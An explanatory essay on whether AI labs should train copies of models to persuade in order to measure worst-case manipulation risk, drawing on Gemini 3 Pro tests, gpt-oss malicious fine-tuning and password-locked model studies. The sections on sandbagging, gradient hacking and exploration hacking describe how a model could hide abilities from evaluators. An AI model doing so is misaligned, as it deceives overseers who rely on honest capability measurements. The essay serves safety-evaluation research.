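# Should AI labs train models to persuade in order to measure how persuasive they could become?

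## What it means to train a model to persuade in order to test it

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, test new models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. One such capability is persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. A company can test a model as it stands, or it can first train a copy to persuade as well as possible and test the copy. Testing the trained copy gives a better idea of how persuasive other people could make the model. But the training also creates a more persuasive model and a method that others could imitate.

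For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, with 610 volunteers from an online research platform. Some of them discussed a topic with the model, which had instructions to win them over to a set position and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Researchers recorded everyone's views before and after, and gave people the chance to donate to a cause or sign a petition. On most measures the model moved people more than the flashcards did, but it did not do significantly better than its predecessor, and its results were well below the level that triggers an alert at the company. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for harmful manipulation, and judged it acceptable to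 deploy.

Those results show what Gemini 3 Pro did when instructed to persuade. The report describes no attempt to train the model to persuade, but a propagandist or a fraud ring with access to such a model might well try. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability measured in a test and what a determined outsider could get from the same model. Google DeepMind allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests, but it is hard to know how wide that margin should be without some idea of how much more persuasive training would make the model.

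### How a model gets its abilities

A language model is a neural network, made of simple processing units connected in layers. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights store what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that it performs better.

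Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. A pretrained model can continue a sermon or a sales pitch in a convincing style, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen examples, such as well-written answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a separate model trained to rate answers. Developers also use post-training to make the model refuse harmful requests.

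Someone who has a model's weights can continue post-training it after the developer stops. This costs far less than building a leading system from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They cannot recall these open-weight models, and the models' safeguards are easier to remove.

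### Elicitation, from prompting to training

Elicitation means using prompting, tools, extra computation or training to bring out the most a model can do, so that a test does not understate its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that without elicitation, evaluators may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could accomplish with a model. How much elicitation is enough depends on whom the lab is worried about, since a well-funded organisation has more skill and computing power than an amateur.

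Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model can argue for a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a city centre. The simplest method is a prompt that tells the model which side to take and perhaps which tactics to use. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro this way. The tester can also give the model a web search tool, or have it criticise and revise each reply before sending it. None of this changes the model's weights, and ordinary customers can do much of it.

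Prompting works badly when the model refuses or gives a weaker response than it could, because a low score is then poor evidence of its ability. The model did worse on health topics than on finance in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that extended the Gemini 3 Pro tests. The researchers suspected that built-in safeguards on health might have made its conversation less engaging. A lab can reduce this problem by testing a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It will do as the tester asks, but it has not been trained to persuade.

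The next step is to have the model draft several replies at each turn of the conversation and have a reward model pick one. The reward model is trained on earlier conversations to predict how far a reply will shift the listener's view. The model that writes the replies keeps its original weights, so an outsider can apply the method even to a model that runs only on a company's own computers.

Elicitation training changes a model's weights. The lab trains a test copy to show as much of a capability as possible, for measurement and not for release. A copy trained to persuade might learn to imitate conversations that changed people's minds, or learn from a reward model's scores. In a large UK study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried both supervised fine-tuning and using a trained model to select replies. Such methods are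 called persuasion post-training when they aim to make an existing model more persuasive. A political campaign could use them as easily as a safety team could. The work counts as elicitation training because of its purpose and how the lab handles the copy afterwards.

OpenAI has done this kind of training for biology and cybersecurity, though not for persuasion. Before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) introduced "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. This means training a model as a capable attacker would, to estimate the worst case. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI argues in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight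 release should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model.

Even thorough training establishes only a lower bound, a level that someone has shown the model can reach. A lab deciding on a release would prefer an upper bound, a level the model cannot exceed, but tests can only estimate that. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives as one reason that a developer probably cannot stand in for the entire machine-learning research community, and methods may improve radically after the weights are released.

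### Persuasion and harmful manipulation

Doctors use persuasion to get patients to take necessary medicine, and swindlers use it to cheat people. Companies and regulators want to prevent harmful manipulation, their risk category for large-scale harm from distorting people's beliefs or behaviour. Some developers include it in their frontier safety frameworks, the published rules for which dangerous capabilities they test and what they do when a model reaches them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse. The threshold in the Gemini 3 Pro case was one of the company's Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risk without added safeguards. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that providers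 must always assess.

Clear cases of rational persuasion and manipulation are easy to tell apart. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that gives you facts so you can make a well-informed decision about your health with a model that uses fear to push you into a harmful decision. According to Akbulut and colleagues, rational persuasion offers evidence that the listener can examine and reject, while manipulation gets around the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

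Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main definitions and gives counterexamples to each. Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which the victim will almost certainly notice. Defining it as any influence by non-rational means includes graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would call manipulative. Defining it as trickery fits gaslighting but not peer pressure, and defining it as pressure short of coercion has the opposite problem. Someone might even manipulate people with accurate information by choosing which facts to present, which makes it harder to judge a chatbot that argues one side of a question using only true statements.

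People also disagree about whether an attempt at manipulation has to succeed to count as harmful. Akbulut and colleagues read EU rules as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They think the process is a harm in itself, because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide. They therefore count manipulative tactics in the transcripts and separately record changes in belief and behaviour. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, because some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons, and a shift on a scale doesn't show whether they did. The same problem arises in training, because a reward model that has learned only which replies shift opinions will score those replies highly whether or not they are fair.

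### How researchers measure persuasion

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants first rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned them either to a treatment group, which talked with a model that argued for a given position, or to a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. Then everyone rated the same statements again.

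Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, in their politics and their stubbornness and everything else, so that a later difference between them comes either from the conversation or from chance. With large groups, chance plays a small part. The control group is there because people's answers drift anyway when someone asks them the same thing twice. The usual measure is the percentage-point shift:

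effect = average final agreement in the treatment group − average final agreement in the control group

In an invented example, two thousand people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre", and the control and treatment groups both start at an average of 45. Afterwards the control group averages 46 and the treatment group 54. The treatment group rose by 9 points and the control group by 1, so the effect is 8 percentage points. That average could mean that everybody shifted a little, or that one person in five shifted by 40 points and the rest didn't move.

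Now suppose the lab trains a copy of the model, and a third group that talks to the copy ends at 58. The copy's effect is 12 points, so training has added 4 percentage points. It has also made the model 50% more persuasive, which is equally correct but sounds more dramatic, so it helps to check which figure a study is quoting.

An effect may also fade. If the lab asks again weeks later and finds the control group still at 46 but the original treatment group down to 50, half of the 8-point effect has lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a follow-up like this after one month.

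Google DeepMind reports odds ratios instead. If 30 in every 100 people who talk to a model sign a petition, and 20 in every 100 in the comparison group do, the odds are 30 to 70 and 20 to 80, and the odds ratio is about 1.7. The company's comparison group also differs, because its participants read flashcards, which can persuade people too. A model will tend to seem less persuasive when compared with flashcards than with no persuasion at all, so results from the two designs can't be compared directly.

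All these figures come from people who agreed to take part in a study, and King cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this general problem the "evaluation gap". It is distinct from the elicitation gap, and the two can skew results in opposite directions. A test may overstate a model's effect on busy people who never asked for a debate and understate what the model could do after training.

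### Two readings of the question, and three decisions

The question is whether a lab should train a model to persuade before deciding that the model, or perhaps the training, is safe.

If the aim is to test the model itself, the lab trains a copy to persuade, measures how persuasive the copy is, and uses the result to decide whether to release the original and with which safeguards. If the lab plans to release the weights openly, it has to get this decision right beforehand, because it cannot take the model back.

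If it is the training, the lab must first judge whether creating the copy is acceptable. Somebody might steal the copy, or the people who talk to it might end up with false beliefs. How serious those dangers are depends partly on how persuasive the copy is, which the lab won't know until it has trained it.

This leaves a lab with three decisions. The first is whether to train at all, since it may learn enough from prompting, using a helpful-only model and selecting among replies. If it does train, it must then decide who can use the trained copy, whether the copy argues with real people and about what, and when to delete it. Akbulut and colleagues had to set conditions even for tests without such training. They worked under an ethics committee chaired by independent academics, used invented supplements and investment funds, and gave participants a debriefing with a compulsory quiz. Finally,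 the lab must decide what to publish, from a bare result to the full method and the weights. A lab can train a model without sharing it. Wallace and colleagues did not release the weights of their maliciously fine-tuned models and published only a high-level account of how they made them.

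## The argument over testing for the worst case

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) called on AI developers to test their most advanced models for abilities that could contribute to very large harms. They worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. Their list of dangerous abilities includes persuasion and manipulation, by which they mean shaping people's beliefs, even towards false ones, and convincing people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. They also wrote that testers would need to draw out hidden abilities, for example by using better prompts or fine-tuning the model. The case for training models to persuade builds on this approach, though they did not discuss that kind of training specifically.

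### Why a lab might train as an outsider would

The argument for worst-case testing starts from the fact that a test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. When a model does badly, the testers may have failed to bring out what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues call this problem "capability overhang" and give GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as an example. It had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step could make it perform much better.

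Cybersecurity provides a more dramatic example. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure for using them. Without any change to its weights, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The UK's AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have. These gains are for other skills, and persuasion may have less room for improvement, but they show that a first test can greatly underestimate a model's ability.

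The next premise is that outsiders may try harder than the lab. A safety team has many capabilities to check before a release date, while a propaganda agency could spend a year on persuasion alone. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state. They add that a state might not bother with a model no better than its own staff, unless the model saved a lot of money or let the state do something new. A persuasive chatbot could meet that condition fairly easily, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

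Finally, a release may be hard to undo even when the weights stay on the company's own computers, because the model can do damage before anyone notices a problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that someone may discover a new elicitation technique after a wide release, revealing that the model was released without sufficient safeguards.

If this is right, the lab should find out before release what an outsider could achieve, by doing the training that an outsider would do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets roughly this standard, saying that a test score should reflect what the model could do with the amount of fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation that a motivated bad actor would use. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning follows the same reasoning.

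### When to trust the result of training

Training helps only if it draws out the model's ability to persuade. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger (2023) looks at how this could fail if a model recognises that it is being tested and performs badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model can easily sandbag a plain test, since nothing penalises it for a poor answer. Training the model on the task makes sandbagging harder, because the training discourages answers that score badly.

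Hubinger considers supervised fine-tuning the more reliable method, provided the training examples are of the same kind as the test. To resist it, a model would have to interfere with how training changes its weights, which Hubinger calls "gradient hacking". That would take a very detailed understanding of its training, so Hubinger expects these tests to remain trustworthy until models are well beyond human ability.

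Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model tries, a weakness that supervised fine-tuning doesn't share. If a model never used its most persuasive arguments, training could not reward them, and the lab would wrongly conclude that the model didn't have them. Hubinger calls this "exploration hacking". One remedy is to start with supervised fine-tuning on human examples, so that the model makes some good attempts, and then improve on them with reinforcement learning.

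Persuasion is a difficult case because researchers can measure whether a conversation changed someone's mind, but nobody can write out the most persuasive conversation possible. A lab that trains a model to imitate skilled campaigners may get a model that persuades about as well as they do, even if it could do better with strategies that no human would use. The lab may also have too few examples. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, which responds to Hubinger, treats such ordinary failures as a greater concern than gradient hacking. So if supervised fine-tuning adds little, other training might still add more. The post also judged that early 2025 models were not capable of carefully targeted sandbagging, but models have improved so much since then that a lab would have to check this again.

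Hubinger distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would try. Fine-tuning tests are suited to measuring capability. If a copy trained to persuade turns out to be very persuasive, the lab learns what a propagandist could do with the model, but not whether the ordinary version would manipulate customers.

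### The objections and the replies

One objection is that the test creates the thing the lab is afraid of. Shevlane and colleagues warn that test results, datasets, elicitation techniques and trained models could all help a bad actor, and that testing can itself hurt people, for example by distressing the paid participants. They also fear that a company will spend less time on safety to catch up if it learns from a competitor's results that it is falling behind.

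Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between training a model with a standard method, such as fine-tuning an existing model, and training that requires a lab to invent something that would count as a research contribution in its own right. They compare the second kind of work to "gain-of-function" research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities to study it, and suggest that such training may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

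The reply is that outsiders could use standard methods to train a similar model to persuade anyway, so the lab's copy adds little danger if the lab prevents leaks and limits side effects. This is a good reply for a lab that uses known techniques, but it gets weaker as the lab becomes more inventive. Inventive training better shows what a clever attacker might do, but it also produces a copy and a method more worth stealing. Google DeepMind describes putting in more effort than a likely attacker as probably too conservative and a poor use of resources, which suggests where to stop.

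Another objection is that no amount of training gives a true upper bound on how persuasive a model could become. Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell whether testers have found the most a model can do, because more training or better tools might always achieve more. OpenAI describes the result of one-time elicitation as a lower bound. But a lab worried about misuse needs to know what the people likely to misuse the model could get from it, not the model's absolute limit, and Barnett and Thiergart accept this.

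*When does capability elicitation bound risk* compares the labour and skill of testers with those of real attackers. A hundred full-time contractors playing the attacker would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists they stand in for, and be more skilled. If outside researchers later publish a better method, the contractors can repeat the test with it. This works while the company controls the weights, since it can still act on a bad result. The comparison is less favourable to testers for persuasion than for terrorism. Advertising and campaign firms test messages for a living and may know more about persuasion than a safety team does, even if the team knows more about training models.

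Critics can also point out that persuasion depends on the audience and on reach as much as on the model. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, note that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it, and that most studies measure only acceptance. In their two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had seen either. Including the cost of reaching people in practice, they estimated that persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods, but the traditional methods were much easier to scale. They concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions theoretical work and simulations suggesting that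 distribution costs, and the difficulty of persuading anyone, will limit the impact.

But the number of people persuaded depends on reach multiplied by persuasiveness, so persuasiveness still matters when reach is low. If training made the chatbots in that study 50% more persuasive, and reaching each voter cost the same, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by a third, to roughly $32 to $49, which would appeal to a campaign on a fixed budget. The training would not make more people willing to talk politics with a chatbot, so a lab should estimate reach separately and not treat a high persuasion score as a forecast of harm.

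The lab also has to choose what to train for. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found almost no correlation between how much each changed support for a petition and how many people it got to sign. A copy trained to change the support people report on a scale might therefore score much higher without being any better at getting them to act. The lab could train and test on actions instead, but it would need to decide in advance which actions it was worried about.

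### Whether a safety margin could do the same job

A lab could avoid the training by adding a safety margin to the score it gets from prompting. Suppose its threshold is an effect of 20 percentage points, and it is confident that training could at most double the effect of prompting. If the prompted model achieves 8 points, a trained copy would achieve at most 16, so the lab can release the model without making one. But if the prompted model achieves 13, training could raise the effect to 26. The lab must then either treat the model as dangerous, perhaps wrongly, or train a copy and measure the effect.

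A lab can't know that doubling is the right allowance unless somebody has trained a model to persuade. That could be a different lab using a different model, although an allowance based on an older model may be too small for a new one. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers already use safety buffers, set as a number of months or as an amount of "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The buffers are meant to give developers time to prepare safeguards before their models reach a threshold. They don't directly measure how far an outsider could improve a model the developer has just tested.

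A margin and a training test can work together. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) consider how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand under EU law, which requires measures to be proportionate. In their account, a test is necessary only if no less burdensome test is at least as effective, where burden means expense and interference with the company's business. They recommend starting with less burdensome tests and moving to more demanding ones when the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. For persuasion training, the danger of making the copy should count as well, which is a further reason to make one only when the less burdensome tests leave real doubt.

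### What a test is worth

The remaining objection is that a worse result may not change any decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the practical value of testing for dangerous capabilities depends on whether the results inform deployment decisions, and that other priorities may override even accurate results. A lab can reduce this problem by writing down in advance what it will do if the trained copy crosses the threshold. If it would do the same thing whatever the result, it has no good reason to run the test for its own decision. The result might still be useful to others, since Barnett and Thiergart see test results as shared evidence that can build support for safety rules.

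Decision theorists measure this by the value of information, which is the expected loss from the best decision without the information minus the expected loss from the best decision with it. The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 30% chance that a trained copy of its model would cross the threshold. If the copy would cross it, releasing the model without safeguards causes harm of 100 in invented units. Safeguards would prevent all of that harm but have drawbacks equivalent to a harm of 20.

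Without a test, the lab has two options:

- release without safeguards: 0.30 × 100 = 30
- release with safeguards: 20

Without a test, the lab does best to use safeguards, which cost 20, less than the expected cost of going without them. With a perfect test, the lab would pay for safeguards only if it needed them. The chance of that is 30%, so the expected cost would be 0.30 × 20 = 6, and the test is worth 20 − 6 = 14. Training the model to persuade therefore makes sense only if the expected harm from the training is below 14.

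If the chance is instead 5%, releasing without safeguards has an expected loss of 5. This is less than the loss of 20 from using safeguards, so the lab would release without them. A perfect test reduces the expected loss to 0.05 × 20 = 1, so it is worth 4. If the training had an expected harm of 5, a lab should go ahead with it when the chance is 30% but not when it is 5%.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test catches 80% of the models that would cross the threshold and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that would not. If the chance of crossing is 30%, the test raises an alarm 31% of the time (24% correctly and 7% falsely), so safeguards cost 6.2 on average. It also misses a dangerous model 6% of the time, which adds 6 in expected harm. The total is 12.2, and the test is worth 7.8, a little over half as much as a perfect one.

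| Chance of crossing the threshold | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a perfect test | Worth of a perfect test | Worth of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 | 11.2 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The test is most useful at 20%, where the two options are equally good without it. At 90% the imperfect test is no use, because the lab should use safeguards even if the test finds no problem.

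Weak training can make a test useless or worse. If a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous and the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, a clear result still leaves a 22% chance of danger, and the lab should use safeguards anyway. A lab that trusted the clear result and released the model without safeguards would have a higher expected loss, 21.8, than if it had never run the test. Shevlane and colleagues call this "overtrust", and it is a reason for a lab that trains a copy to train it properly.

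It also matters who gains from the test. At 30%, the lab would have released an untested model with safeguards, so the perfect test prevents no harm to the public. All 14 units of gain come from skipping unnecessary safeguards. The imperfect test saves the lab 13.8 units on safeguards but exposes the public to 6 units of additional expected harm. At 5%, the public benefits because the test catches dangerous models that the lab would have released without safeguards. A lab might also count only part of the harm. If it counted just 10 of the 100 units, it would never pay 20 for safeguards, whatever the test showed.

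The lab should also compare the training with the next best test. If selecting among replies already provides 10 of the 14 units, training a copy adds at most 4, and the lab should weigh the dangers of training against those 4.

### How the answer depends on access to the model

The case for worst-case testing is clearest for open-weight models. Anyone with enough skill can do the training, which Barnett and Thiergart say puts attackers on essentially the same footing as the evaluators. Because outsiders can also remove the safeguards, the lab's main alternative to release is to keep the weights private, and the loss from doing so may be much greater than 20. If that loss is 60 and the chance of danger is 30%, the lab would release an untested model, because the expected harm is 30, which is less than 60. A perfect test would protect the public here, since the lab would withhold the model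 if it were dangerous. The expected loss would fall to 0.30 × 60 = 18, so the test is worth 12. The lab still has to add a margin for methods that appear after the release.

Some companies keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it through an online service. The company can inspect the training data, refuse suspicious jobs and close accounts. A sensible test would send a persuasion-training job through the same service, with the same checks, and measure how persuasive the resulting model was. Training with full access to the weights would show what someone who stole them could do, which may be much more than a customer could. The company can respond cautiously to a bad result, because it can restrict fine-tuning and still sell access to the ordinary model.

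When only the lab can train the model, outsiders can still write prompts, add tools and pick the best of several replies. The lab can test these methods directly with a helpful-only model, and repeat the tests as the methods improve. A copy trained to persuade would overstate what most outsiders could do. It is somewhat useful as a conservative check, because if it falls well below the threshold, people with less access probably will too. But if the model is near the threshold, the lab would take on the risks of the training to measure a threat that may not exist.

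This depends on the weights staying private. Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that determined states could already steal them, and a lab that expects theft should test almost as if it were releasing the weights. Outsiders may also be able to train a different model on a closed model's replies, an approach that *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) examines for other dangerous capabilities. The lab may keep training its model too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on user feedback could make AI-generated content more persuasive, so a company would need to test each new version even if it never set out to build a persuasive model.

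## Experiments on drawing out other capabilities by training

Most of the evidence on whether training brings out abilities that prompting misses comes from programming, mathematics, biology and cybersecurity. It gives a lab worried about persuasion some idea of how large an elicitation gap can be and how training can fail to close one.

### What post-training adds

The claim that elicitation can be worth five to twenty times more training computation, which the AI Security Institute repeats, appears to come from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a calculator or picking the best of many answers, and wanted to compare them all on one scale. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C scores 40% on a test, and a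 technique raises its score to 50%. They asked how much computing, C′, the model would have needed to reach 50% without the technique. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues quote $50 million for GPT-4's computing, so fine-tuning it would typically cost under $500,000.

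Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and were not highly confident in any single estimate. Each gain also applies to a particular kind of test, whereas more training computation tends to help with everything. The survey doesn't show that training beats prompting, because some of the largest gains came from prompts alone. Showing a model a few solved examples gave a gain above 26 on one set of language tests. The five-to-twenty figure is a good reason to distrust a careless test, but it is weak evidence of how much training would add to a careful one.

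The technique in the survey that most resembles persuasion training is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned it using a reward model that predicted which answers people would prefer. The estimated gain was above 3,900 for following instructions, above 130 on some other language tests, and zero on many more. Training on human judgements can evidently greatly improve the skill people were judging without improving other skills.

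METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured gains directly on 195 tasks, mostly in programming and reasoning. The pretrained version of GPT-4 completed 5% of them, which rose to 30% after OpenAI's post-training. METR then added better prompts and tools, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings, which chose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the figure to 38%, but the increase could be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once somebody has competently fine-tuned it for this sort of work. It still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service.

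Companies put great effort into training models to write code and use tools and, as far as outsiders can tell, much less into training them to persuade people. METR suggested that dangerous abilities might be further from what OpenAI had already trained for, which would leave more room for easy gains. This may well be true of persuasion. But ordinary post-training already teaches a model to write clearly and respond to what someone has just said, which is a good part of persuasion.

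In guidelines on elicitation published the same year, METR (2024) recommends that testers estimate the score a model could reach with a plausible amount of further improvement, without having to make all the improvements themselves. Testers start with at least basic fine-tuning, then sort the model's failures on a set of practice tasks into two kinds. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that works everywhere, as when the model refuses on ethical grounds or a software bug cuts off its instructions. Testers fix these or count the attempt as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical idea, have no obvious fix. Testers try to train them away on the practice tasks, but any that recur in the final test still count in the score. At the end, testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to. METR described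 these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", since it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

The guidelines only partly fit persuasion. A refusal to argue for a congestion charge is plainly a spurious failure, but the tester can't count it as a success, because a persuasive conversation has no pass mark. The tester has to remove the refusal and start again with a new listener. A dull argument is harder to classify. It might be the best the model can do, or it might come from the even-handed manner that a company trains into its assistant, and it is hard to tell which without training the model further.

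### Password-locked models

Testers rarely know whether they have brought out everything a model can do, because they have nothing to compare their result with. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by building models with a hidden ability of known strength. They trained each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password by training the model further.

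In tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns less from a single letter than from a full written solution. Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed that training on one correct answer could restore a model's full performance where prompting was unreliable. This again held only for tasks with clear correct answers.

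Training on poor examples recovered less of the locked model's ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a relatively weak model, the locked model outperformed Llama but still fell short of its own full ability, however many examples they used. Supervised fine-tuning also fell short on code critiques, in which the model had to explain why a piece of code was wrong. The examples for this task were good, but the model probably couldn't imitate them closely.

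The researchers also tried training without any good examples. They had the model attempt many problems, trained it on the best tenth of its answers, and repeated this. The method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in code critiques. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very small model that was bad at the subject, so there were few correct answers to reward. Hubinger had warned that a model might resist reinforcement learning by never trying its best strategies. Training stalled in mathematics even though these models were not deliberately resisting it.

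The experiments used small models, and an artificial lock may be easier to remove than a natural one. In a simplified version of the experiment, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to remove. A password-locked model also already has the ability and will display it if given the right prompt, so the experiments measure only how well training recovers existing skills. Training a model to persuade might recover skills that its polite habits hide, but it might also teach new ones.

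### The malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

The closest precedent for training a model to persuade in order to test it is OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss before it released the model's weights in August 2025. OpenAI's safety framework at the time tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, but not persuasion. OpenAI trained the model for biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI research because it thought a little more training was unlikely to bring the model close to a dangerous level.

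Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained it to answer specialist biology questions while browsing the web. They also trained it on 264 cybersecurity challenges of the "capture the flag" type, which require breaking into a program or cracking a code to obtain a hidden string of text. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

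The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the trained copy of gpt-oss did worse than o3, it was presumably below High too. The results below come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

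| Test | Experts' score | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Trained gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | about 20% | higher | lower |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on biology knowledge | 80% | lower | 1 point higher |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | lower | lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | lower | lower |
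| Professional hacking challenges | not measured | – | 3 points lower |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without help | not measured | – | both 0% |

The paper used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one, so their figures differ slightly. In the model card, o3 came first on the multiple-choice questions too.

The biology scores rose sharply during training. On the long written answers, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused every question, while the trained copy outscored the experts. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Neither helped in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused the hacking tasks and the trained copy didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Its score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error.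 The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points.

So a lab that had tested only a helpful-only model with a good browser would probably have found most of the biological danger, because the specialised training added less. That fits METR's experience with GPT-4, since OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning. This result is weaker evidence about persuasion, because a model may have had no comparable training in it.

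Wallace and colleagues also asked whether gpt-oss would give attackers anything new, by comparing it with three open-weight models that anyone could already download (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). On four further biology tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the trained copy scored on average about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, at least one of the open models came close to gpt-oss as released. The team did not fine-tune the other models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from them, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. They also pointed out that such comparisons could miss a gradual build-up, in which a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, reaches a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

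OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after the training. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model. In a later conference version, they made the more modest claim that the results led them to believe the new harm from the release was limited.

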